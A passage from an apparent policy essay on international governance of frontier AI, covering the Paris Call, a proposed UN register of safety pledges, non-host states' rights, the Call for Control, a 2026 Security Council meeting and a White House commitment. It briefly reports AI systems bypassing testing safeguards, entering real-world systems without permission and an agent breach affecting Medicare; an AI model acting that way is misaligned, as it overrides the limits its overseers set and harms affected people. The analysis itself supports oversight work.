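The declaration remains open to new signatories, and the list was still being updated on the day of the meeting, according to Canada's page. Ten companies signed but only seven had attended, so at least three signed without taking part. Major signatories can take years to join such agreements. The United States stayed out of the Christchurch Call in 2019 and joined under a new president in 2021, two years after Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Britain may also pursue the subject through the G20 group of large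 economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

#### Whether the text lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc's report points to the lack of shared limits on risk. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the text has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and that no international authority could order a developer to suspend a model.

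CeSIA had set out its preferred alternative earlier, after India's AI summit. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, published in its cesiafr newsletter, called for an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to set common red lines and verify compliance. It predicted that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles, and Anthropic's revision of its pledge is some evidence for this. An agency with such powers would need the agreement of the United States and China, though, and neither signed even the voluntary text. CeSIA's criticism is correct, but it is a stronger argument for improving the Paris Call than for doing without it in the meantime.

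### What recognition can do that a treaty cannot

The clearest advantage of recognition is speed. The Paris Call took months and did not need any parliament's approval, while the treaty on business and human rights is still unfinished after twelve years. Companies that already keep their pledges also do not have to change anything.

Recognition can also cover companies that are willing to make commitments when their governments are not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed in Paris, although the US government did not. A treaty that the United States refused to join could not have imposed duties on them through the US government. Recognition could in principle cover Chinese developers in the same way, though a Chinese company would find it harder to sign a text that its government disliked.

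Legislatures can also base laws on pledges. California's legislature treated published safety frameworks as an established practice when it made them compulsory. A register would give other legislatures agreed wording and a record of which companies had managed to follow it.

The case against recognition is that companies may get credit without doing the work. A UN endorsement is valuable to companies that sell to governments and worry about their public image, and the Global Compact gave it in return for only an annual report. A modest text could also become the most anyone asks for. A developer could tell a legislature that it already follows the standard the UN has welcomed, and a government that opposes regulation could make the same argument. Recognition also doesn't affect companies that never sign, which may well be the least careful ones.

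### Conditions that would make it worth giving

States could meet several of these objections by attaching conditions. A resolution might say:

A General Assembly resolution could, for example, request the Secretary-General to keep a public register of safety pledges by frontier AI developers. The register would include only developers whose safety frameworks set risk thresholds and state when they will halt development and deployment. The resolution would also request independent assessors to examine each developer's conduct every year and publish their findings. A developer that weakened its pledge or failed an assessment would leave the register until the assessors had reviewed its case. The resolution would affirm that registration does not show that a model is safe and does not limit any state's power to regulate. The register would close after four years unless the Assembly renewed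 it and updated its conditions.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 deal with credit that companies have not earned. The assessors would look at companies' conduct, which the Global Compact mostly does not do. Removal would be automatic, so diplomats would not have to vote against a powerful country's leading company. Paragraph 4 would have removed Anthropic from the register in February 2026. Anthropic could have argued for readmission, and the assessors would have had to say publicly whether its reasons were good enough.

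Paragraphs 2, 5 and 6 are meant to stop a weak text from becoming the norm. The minimum contents exclude the emptiest frameworks. A company that used its registration to argue against stricter national law would contradict the resolution it was citing. The closing date is meant to avoid the problem with conflict diamonds, where changing an old definition requires everyone's consent. Under the resolution, the old conditions would lapse unless a majority acted, though a majority could also renew them unchanged.

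The assessors would need access, and companies would resist giving it. Diario Huarpe describes a continuing dispute in which researchers say rigorous audits require deep access to a system, while companies say too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data. In Paris, developers agreed to support outside evaluation only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company that admits few outsiders continue to do so. The resolution could allow assessors to work on the company's premises and publish conclusions without the underlying data, and a developer that refused these terms would not qualify.

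None of these paragraphs would affect a company that does not want to be on the register. Such a company would need a financial reason to join. Governments could buy frontier AI services only from registered developers, as the State Department did with security guards, and the UN could apply the same rule to its own purchases. Google and Meta might then reconsider. The rule would put little pressure on a developer that sells mainly to consumers or gives its models away, and none on one whose main customer is a government outside the arrangement.

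Stricter conditions would also shorten the list. At the end of 2025 only six of the twenty Seoul signatories clearly met the conditions in paragraph 2, and one of them, Anthropic, has since dropped its pledge to pause. A register of five companies would give governments more information than a declaration signed by twenty, because someone outside each company would have checked that it met the conditions, but the register would look like a failure by comparison. Governments that prefer a longer list could keep the open register and mark the companies that have passed an assessment, although companies would then have less to lose by failing one.

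## What states without frontier developers would do

A state without a frontier developer can promise to regulate frontier developers and comply by doing nothing. Six states host the Seoul signatories, and Britain would also count as a host because of Google DeepMind. That leaves about 186 non-host states among the UN's 193 members. If Kenya, for example, accepted a duty to require safety frameworks, it would have no company to regulate and no risk of breaching the duty. Its compliance would also make nobody safer, because the models that could harm Kenyans come from abroad. Kenya would benefit only if the host states joined and complied.

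### How the three options differ for them

This problem is worst for a duty to regulate. Kenya could meet the simplest form of that duty with a vote and perhaps a short law that applied to nobody. Certification would be a heavier burden, because the import restrictions Trager and colleagues propose could be very expensive for a small economy that buys most of its software abroad.

State reporting suits non-host states better. Kenya, for example, would have nothing to report but would receive every other state's reports. It has no legal power to demand documents from OpenAI or Zhipu, so even a one-page report from the US or Chinese government could give it new information. An incident notice would be useful immediately if a Kenyan official read it.

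Recognition takes only a vote and changes little by itself. One small government buys too little to make companies want a place on a register, but governments can pool their orders. Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines jointly through a regional fund since the late 1970s.

### Five positions a non-host state can occupy

States without frontier developers are exposed to frontier AI in different ways, and an agreement could give them duties and rights that match their exposure. A state can be exposed in several ways at once.

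| Position | A duty it could bear | A right it could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Market for the models | Collect users' reports of serious harm and pass them on | See test results before a model goes on sale |
| Site of data centres | Know who rents large amounts of computing, and refuse developers that no host state regulates | Know when a dangerous model is on its territory |
| Place where harm falls | Staff a contact point and share evidence | Receive prompt notice and technical help |
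| Supplier of evaluators | Keep evaluators independent and protect secrets | Test models and help to write the testing standards |
| Possible future host | Warn others when a local developer nears the frontier | Get help with setting up a regulator, and fair access to chips |

Nearly every state is a market for AI and could set conditions on access to it, but such laws work best for a market as large as the EU, because a developer can leave a small one. Access to test results would therefore be more useful to most countries than the power to impose fines. ABC Color reported that the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to collect non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, which any country could read. But the most worrying results, such as those on biological weapons, would probably count as sensitive and be left out.

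A state with large data centres can do more. In July 2025 Malaysia, where foreign companies were building many of them, began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. It could also require data centres to report any customer that rented enough computing to train a frontier model. In return, it would need to be told if those computers held a model with dangerous capabilities, because thieves might try to steal the weights. Norway and Britain agreed in November 2026 to explore secure commercial hosting of each other's computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Such an agreement would be a natural place for this rule.

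In the Medicare case, the harm occurred, or could have occurred, in Australia. A contact point staffed around the clock might have confirmed the vulnerability sooner after OpenAI sent its email, but it could not have made OpenAI send it earlier. Poorer countries would also need outside engineers to find out what an agent had done on their servers.

Non-host states can also supply evaluators. According to the UK government, leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes that would share information about models' risks and monitor incidents. Its early members included Kenya, Singapore, Australia and Japan. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay. Safeguards that work in English can fail in a language that the developer rarely tests, so evaluators from these countries can find faults that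 the developer would miss. Developers would want a guarantee that governments could not pass what their evaluators learned to local start-ups.

The last position matters because a state can become a host quickly. Manus moved to Singapore, for example, and if it had built frontier models, Singapore might have become a host. The duty should begin before a state becomes a host, for instance when a company plans a training run above an agreed size. A possible future host would want something in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but it also affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy. If an AI agreement restricted chips without a similar assurance, other countries could reasonably suspect the existing hosts of protecting their lead.

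### Inspecting foreign ships

Most coastal states own few of the ships that pass them, but they can inspect foreign ships in their ports, a practice called port-state control. Ships are subject to the law of the state whose flag they fly, and some flag states check very little. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries agreed in Paris to coordinate their port inspections.

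An inspector starts with the ship's certificates. If the certificates or the ship's condition raise doubts, the inspector looks more closely and can detain the ship until the owner repairs serious faults. A ship that inspectors keep detaining can lose access to every port in the region. The region's authorities share a database, so a ship that has just passed in Rotterdam will not normally face the same inspection in Lisbon a week later. They rank flag states by their ships' records and inspect ships from the worst performers more often. A flag state cannot protect its ships by staying out of the safety treaties, because inspectors must not treat those ships more favourably than others.

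Non-host states could pool tests of AI models in the same way. Kenya, Chile and Indonesia could accept Singapore's test results, and together they could publish a ranking of host states by how well their developers' models performed. This would give states with few engineers a share in real inspections without needing the host states' consent.

The comparison with port inspections is limited because inspectors can board a ship in port, while a model usually runs on computers abroad. Evaluators could query the model as any customer can, but they would need the developer's help to examine its weights or see the company's internal tests. Detaining one ship does little harm to a port, but blocking a popular model would be harder because it would disrupt the country's own businesses.

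### The ozone fund and limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, also placed obligations on countries that did not make them. These countries had to reduce their use of the chemicals and report on it every year, and later had to license imports and exports. Developing countries that used small amounts got ten extra years for most of the cuts.

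China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra costs of compliance. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, some of it for small ozone offices inside governments. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

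The protocol also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it met the same limits as parties. The trade restrictions were one reason every UN member eventually joined, and another was that manufacturers had developed substitutes.

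A similar fund for AI could pay for evaluators, contact points and legal advice. It would probably cost far less than replacing refrigerators and factory equipment, since it would mostly pay for people and access to computing. It would also give states without frontier developers a reason to accept duties of their own.

The trade limits are harder to copy, for the same reason that import bans would put little pressure on the United States. If the United States and China both stayed outside an AI agreement, a ban on trade with non-parties would cut members off from most frontier models.

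### A right to refuse hazardous chemicals

The 1998 Rotterdam Convention gives importing states a right called prior informed consent over pesticides and industrial chemicals that governments have banned or severely restricted to protect health or the environment. When the parties add a chemical to the convention's list, the secretariat sends each of them a summary of the chemical's dangers. Each government then has nine months to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions, and exporting states must make their companies comply with its decision. A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop making it at home, so it cannot use the procedure to favour its own producers.

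The right could take this form for AI:

> *Illustrative clause.* Before a developer offers a model that has reached a threshold for severe risk to customers in another party's territory, the host state shall send that party a summary of the test results. That party may accept the model, refuse it or set conditions. The host state shall require the developer to comply with that decision.

This clause would help small countries more than a market-access law of their own would. Kenya could not easily punish a company in California, but under the clause the United States would have to enforce Kenya's decision. The clause would also give non-host states a reason to care whether host states regulate well, because a host with no power over its developers could not enforce other states' decisions.

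Speed is the most obvious difficulty. A nine-month deadline would be too long to be useful for models that companies replace several times a year, but few governments could judge the test results in nine days. Regional groups could issue joint recommendations, which their members would follow unless they objected. Some users would also evade a refusal by disguising their location.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Published weights spread across borders, so a right of refusal would let any one government veto publication for the whole world, which no host state would accept. For these models, non-host states could realistically claim only advance notice and the test results.

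Drafters should also avoid the Rotterdam Convention's requirement that countries agree by consensus on which chemicals to list. A few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006, although the convention's scientific committee recommended it. An AI agreement could instead apply the right automatically to any model that reached an agreed threshold.

### What these states have asked for

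Most governments had no part in the early agreements on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN, while Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. The initiatives were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Seoul ministerial statement.

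| UN regional group | Members in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The choice of initiatives partly explains this result. The G7 and the G20 are closed groups, and the advisory body did not count countries that took part only through the EU or the African Union. It also left out a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. But a different sample would hardly have removed the gap between Africa and Western Europe.

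Participation has widened since then. Cambodia, Chile, Djibouti and Indonesia were among the signatories of the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. In July 2026 all 193 UN members had a seat at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, no earlier international forum on AI had included them all. El Salvador and Estonia, both non-host states, were the co-chairs. Attendance does not guarantee influence, however, and in 2025 the ITU judged that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice.

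These states now talk about AI far more than they did. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The main themes were control, accountability and fair access. Access can conflict with safety, because a government that worries most about missing the benefits of AI may resist any rule that delays a model or makes it more expensive.

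The advisory body's proposals mostly concern access and information. They include a fund, a network to build expertise, and regular talks in which governments could share incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. Sharing would be voluntary, so a country harmed by a foreign model could tell others what had happened but could not require the host state to do so.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

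The most detailed recent request from non-host states is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The text refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It also cites warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks.

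The version on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 first endorsers. They represent 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- **Nordic and Baltic states:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission
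- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Other regions:** Australia and Canada

Of the states on the list, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates host a company that signed the Seoul commitments. More than half are European and none is from Latin America, so the list does not match the 118 countries that had been left out. A day later, the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

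Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The same reason applies to most of the Call's endorsers. Australia had a more immediate reason, the Medicare breach, which Albanese made public days after endorsing the Call.

#### Its demands

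The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks. This is firmer than the Seoul text, which allows a company to explain that no outsiders take part. But the Call addresses this demand only to companies. Governments would have to make the testing mandatory by law, and the Call does not ask them to. It also does not mention withholding a model that fails.

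The Call separately asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". These requests come close to the rights to notice, test results and help with building capacity. The Call does not mention compensation for harm or a right to refuse a model, and it gives non-host states no duties of their own.

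Finally, the Call asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors to civil nuclear sites. The Call's wording is more modest, because an institution that enables verification might only help others to verify.

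Shared thresholds would still be an advance on the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own. Crossing one would lead to a meeting, giving non-host states at least a chance to question the host before a crisis. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Guterres welcomed the Call, which remains open to other leaders.

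The Call for Control has had some effect on later texts. Canada names six states as signatories of the Paris Call, and five of them had already endorsed the Call for Control. Of those five, all except Canada are non-host states. The Paris Call, which the Élysée published, cites the Call for Control but does not adopt its proposal for a UN institution.

### Whether a majority would write rules for a few

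Host states could object that about 186 governments with no industry to lose would vote for rules that only seven had to follow. Such a majority might set thresholds carelessly, or demand technology and money in exchange for its support.

The history of the law of the sea partly supports this objection. Developing countries had a majority in the talks that produced the 1982 convention, and they won rules on seabed mining that limited production and required companies to share technology. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. In 1994 governments removed the disputed rules and gave groups of states with large mining interests the power to block decisions in the Seabed Authority's council. Most rich countries then joined, though not the United States.

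This history also shows that a majority cannot impose a treaty on states that refuse it, and the committee vote on autonomous weapons had no binding force. Non-host states are therefore more likely to write rules that host states ignore than rules that constrain them. Under the present arrangement, a few governments and companies decide on risks for everyone else. People in Kenya would have no vote on a Californian threshold for biological weapons, although a pandemic would reach them too.

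A fairer voting rule could follow the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten existing limits for everyone by a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries. An AI agreement could require majorities of both hosts and non-hosts. But with only seven hosts, Britain, Canada, France and South Korea could outvote the United States and China. The two largest hosts would probably demand a veto, at least on the thresholds.

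Giving non-host states real duties would reduce the problem of states voting on standards that place no burden on them. A government that had to monitor its data centres and staff a contact point would have to consider whether a new standard was practical. It would still know less about frontier models than a host state, so it would also need access to test results.

### A seat without influence

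The opposite worry is that non-host states would attend every meeting but have no influence. At the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

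The same summit produced an example of what critics fear. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission of more than 40 leaders, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission aims to widen access to AI but cannot make rules, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member. It is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010, but a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

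Non-host states may have more influence over technical standards, because the people who write a test decide what counts as a safe model. China has understood this, and at the summit a Chinese state-backed academy led work on a system for testing models, built on a standard that the ITU adopted in March 2025. Smaller countries can join such groups, but they need engineers who can spend months on the work. Since 2003 a trust fund has helped officials from poorer countries take part in the body that writes international food standards. A similar fund for AI would cost little and would help Kenya more than another speech at the UN would.

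Rights that a state can use alone would also help, because they do not depend on winning a vote. If a treaty gave Kenya a right to notice of incidents, Kenya could invoke it even if every other member was indifferent. Of the rights discussed here, non-host states should probably seek notice first. A host state could grant it without letting anyone else set its thresholds, and a country with very few experts could still disconnect a server when warned.

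## Whether host states would consent, and to what kind of instrument

Even a right to prompt notice of incidents depends on host states agreeing to give that notice. The United States, which hosts most of the Seoul signatories, rejects global governance of AI. China says it wants a global framework but has been vague about what it would require of Chinese developers.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

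France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm.

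Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", as reported in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He had also rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in remarks to the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

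Kratsios did leave room for some cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. The United States also reached a deal with China on AI incidents around the time of the meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow. This administration would clearly reject an international body that certified American regulation. It might accept a promise to exchange incident notices, because Washington would keep control of its own rules.

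A treaty could also leave all regulation to national authorities, which would answer the objection to global control. But the administration has opposed AI laws in US states too, so it would probably resist a duty to regulate even without international supervision.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of his speech, he called for a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible, and for the UN to be its main channel. He also wanted better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. dpa-AFX quotes him as saying that technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public".

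This sounds close to a duty on host states, but Fu did not propose risk thresholds, inspections or a point at which a developer must stop. Much of his speech was about access. He said countries should be free to choose their AI suppliers, and he criticised "certain major Powers" for seeking to keep their technological lead through monopoly. China already supervises its developers closely, so a duty to regulate them might require little change, but letting foreigners check that supervision would be a much larger concession.

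The other two host states on the Council were more supportive of common rules. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their first duty of protecting their people. He called for rigorous testing, government access to information about what companies are doing, and "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such principles and standards need not be binding, however.

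Russia hosts none of the Seoul signatories but has a veto in the Security Council. Its representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. This position would rule out a strong international regulator and might also exclude companies from the talks.

Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were not members of the Council. Canada and the Emirates had endorsed the Call for Control two days earlier, but South Korea had not.

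### What the company heads asked for

Four guests from outside government briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models; and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* had reported that two Chinese developers would also speak, but Xinhua's reports on the meeting do not mention them.

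Their requests, as described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped considerably:

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; common tests; notice of serious incidents |
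| Delangue | Global standards for disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |
| Bengio | A common definition of an incident; a shared reporting mechanism; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

All four wanted better incident reporting, which is also the subject of the deal between the United States and China. Incident reporting therefore has the widest support of anything on the Seoul agenda, although the Seoul text hardly mentions it.

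Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. This resembles the promise in Seoul paragraph IV, but he presented it as something companies should do. He did say that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei's request for verification came closest to an obligation on states, because a government would have to let others examine its developers.

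The proposed ban on biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, partly because most of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means and requires them to stop people under their jurisdiction from doing so. A new agreement would add something only if it specified what governments must require of AI developers whose models could help people develop these weapons.

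### The White House commitment

Six days after the Council meeting, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but five other American signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the new commitment.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

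1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls work as intended.
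4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The commitment is stronger than Seoul paragraph VIII on outside checks, and its wording on hacking fits the Medicare breach well. But the four layers contain no risk thresholds, no promise to publish a framework and no promise to hold back a model. If the imaginary developer released a model that exceeded the company's own biological threshold, its controls might still have worked perfectly, by detecting the danger and reporting it to the board. A critic could say that the company had failed to fix the problem, but the text does not define what counts as a problem.

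Near the end of the agreement, the signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They set no date and ask nobody to draft a law. The sentence is still useful to anyone who wants a law, because Trump and six companies have accepted in writing that codification could be reasonable. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nevertheless describes the agreement as a decision to stick to self-regulation.

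#### Whether Trump's signature puts a duty on the United States

The president's signature almost certainly does not commit the country internationally, although a president's signature can. The commitment is not a treaty, because no other state is a party. The International Court of Justice similarly held in 1952 that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was a contract, not a treaty between Iran and Britain.

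A state can also bind itself by a public statement. In 1974 the Court held that France was bound by public statements from its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the statements were clear and France intended to be bound by them. The White House text fails this test because its four promises are about what companies will do, and it does not say what the government will do. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes the document for leaving the government's role unclear, including when and how it may intervene.

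The signature could still matter as evidence of what the US government knew, which affects whether it has exercised due diligence. The president has now signed a document that names biological and chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. If an American model later caused serious harm abroad in one of these ways, the government would find it difficult to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

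The companies may face more legal consequences than the government does. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The commission has power over deceptive business practices and has used it for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. But it could ignore a broken AI promise, and no foreign government could make it act.

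### The Second Committee's vote on a Russian draft

In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The committee deals with economic and financial questions, and all 193 members of the General Assembly can sit on it. The vote probably took place on 24 November, the date the Russian news site 72news quotes from Russia's UN mission. EconoTimes gives 25 November, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) appeared when it was still 24 November in New York.

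The 13-point draft supports two UN bodies, the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and calls for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, says the draft also calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. None of these accounts mentions safety frameworks, risk thresholds or any duty to control a developer.

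Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted in favour. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and in setting its rules. The objections were mostly about process:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had started.
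- Britain said the vote showed that the text had no consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western objections as tricks to delay important decisions, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The same states vote there, so the result will probably be similar.

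The division is new. In 2024 the Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China, both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, also by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But in early 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations.

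The EU had welcomed the two bodies in 2025 but opposed the Russian draft about them a year later, so not all 57 votes against the draft were votes against UN work on AI. Some were probably votes against Russia, which has been at war with Ukraine since 2022. A similar text from Kenya or Brazil might have won more support.

#### What a split vote can establish

A resolution needs only a majority of those voting yes or no, so 79 votes were enough in the committee. Such a majority could set up a register of company pledges or a voluntary reporting system. The vote can also show which governments might join a treaty.

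A General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a host state to regulate its developers, and it is poor evidence of customary law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish a rule of customary law, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The Court has also said that the practice of the states most affected matters when a new custom forms. For AI, those states would include the host states, and at least the United States, Britain and Canada objected to the Russian draft.

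Seventy-nine states are also only 41% of the UN's members, so a consensus text with weaker wording might influence host states more than a demanding one that the United States voted against.

### Which instrument host states might accept

The possible instruments differ in who has to agree and in what they could achieve.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Legal force | Best use for the Seoul promises |
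|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting | Recommends to states; directs the Secretariat | A register, a reporting form or recommended national laws |
| Joint declaration | Each government that signs | Normally political only | Shared principles among host states |
| Framework treaty | Each state that joins | Binding, but general | Incident notices, contact points and regular meetings |
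| Protocol to that treaty | Each state that joins the protocol | Binding and specific | Required safety frameworks and shared thresholds |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Can bind every UN member | A short list of extreme risks |

The Security Council has used a binding resolution to make states control private parties. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could in theory extend this requirement to AI models that help non-state actors acquire these weapons, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, which both have a veto.

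A framework treaty sets out general duties and a procedure for adding stricter ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research and cooperation on the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, the first treaty could cover incident notices and annual reports, and a protocol could later require safety frameworks. A state could join the first without accepting the second. The risk is that states never adopt the protocol, or adopt it without the United States, and that governments treat the mild first treaty as enough.

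Ratification is another obstacle in the United States, where a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents sometimes avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, because its laws already let it comply. A federal law on frontier AI, such as a version of the FRONTIER Act, could allow the United States to accept a duty to require frameworks in the same way, but Congress would have to pass that law first.

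### Two soft texts that became treaties

States' duty to supervise private companies in space began in a non-binding text, a declaration of legal principles for outer space that the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1963. The declaration's sentence on authorising and supervising private activities became binding, with small changes, in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

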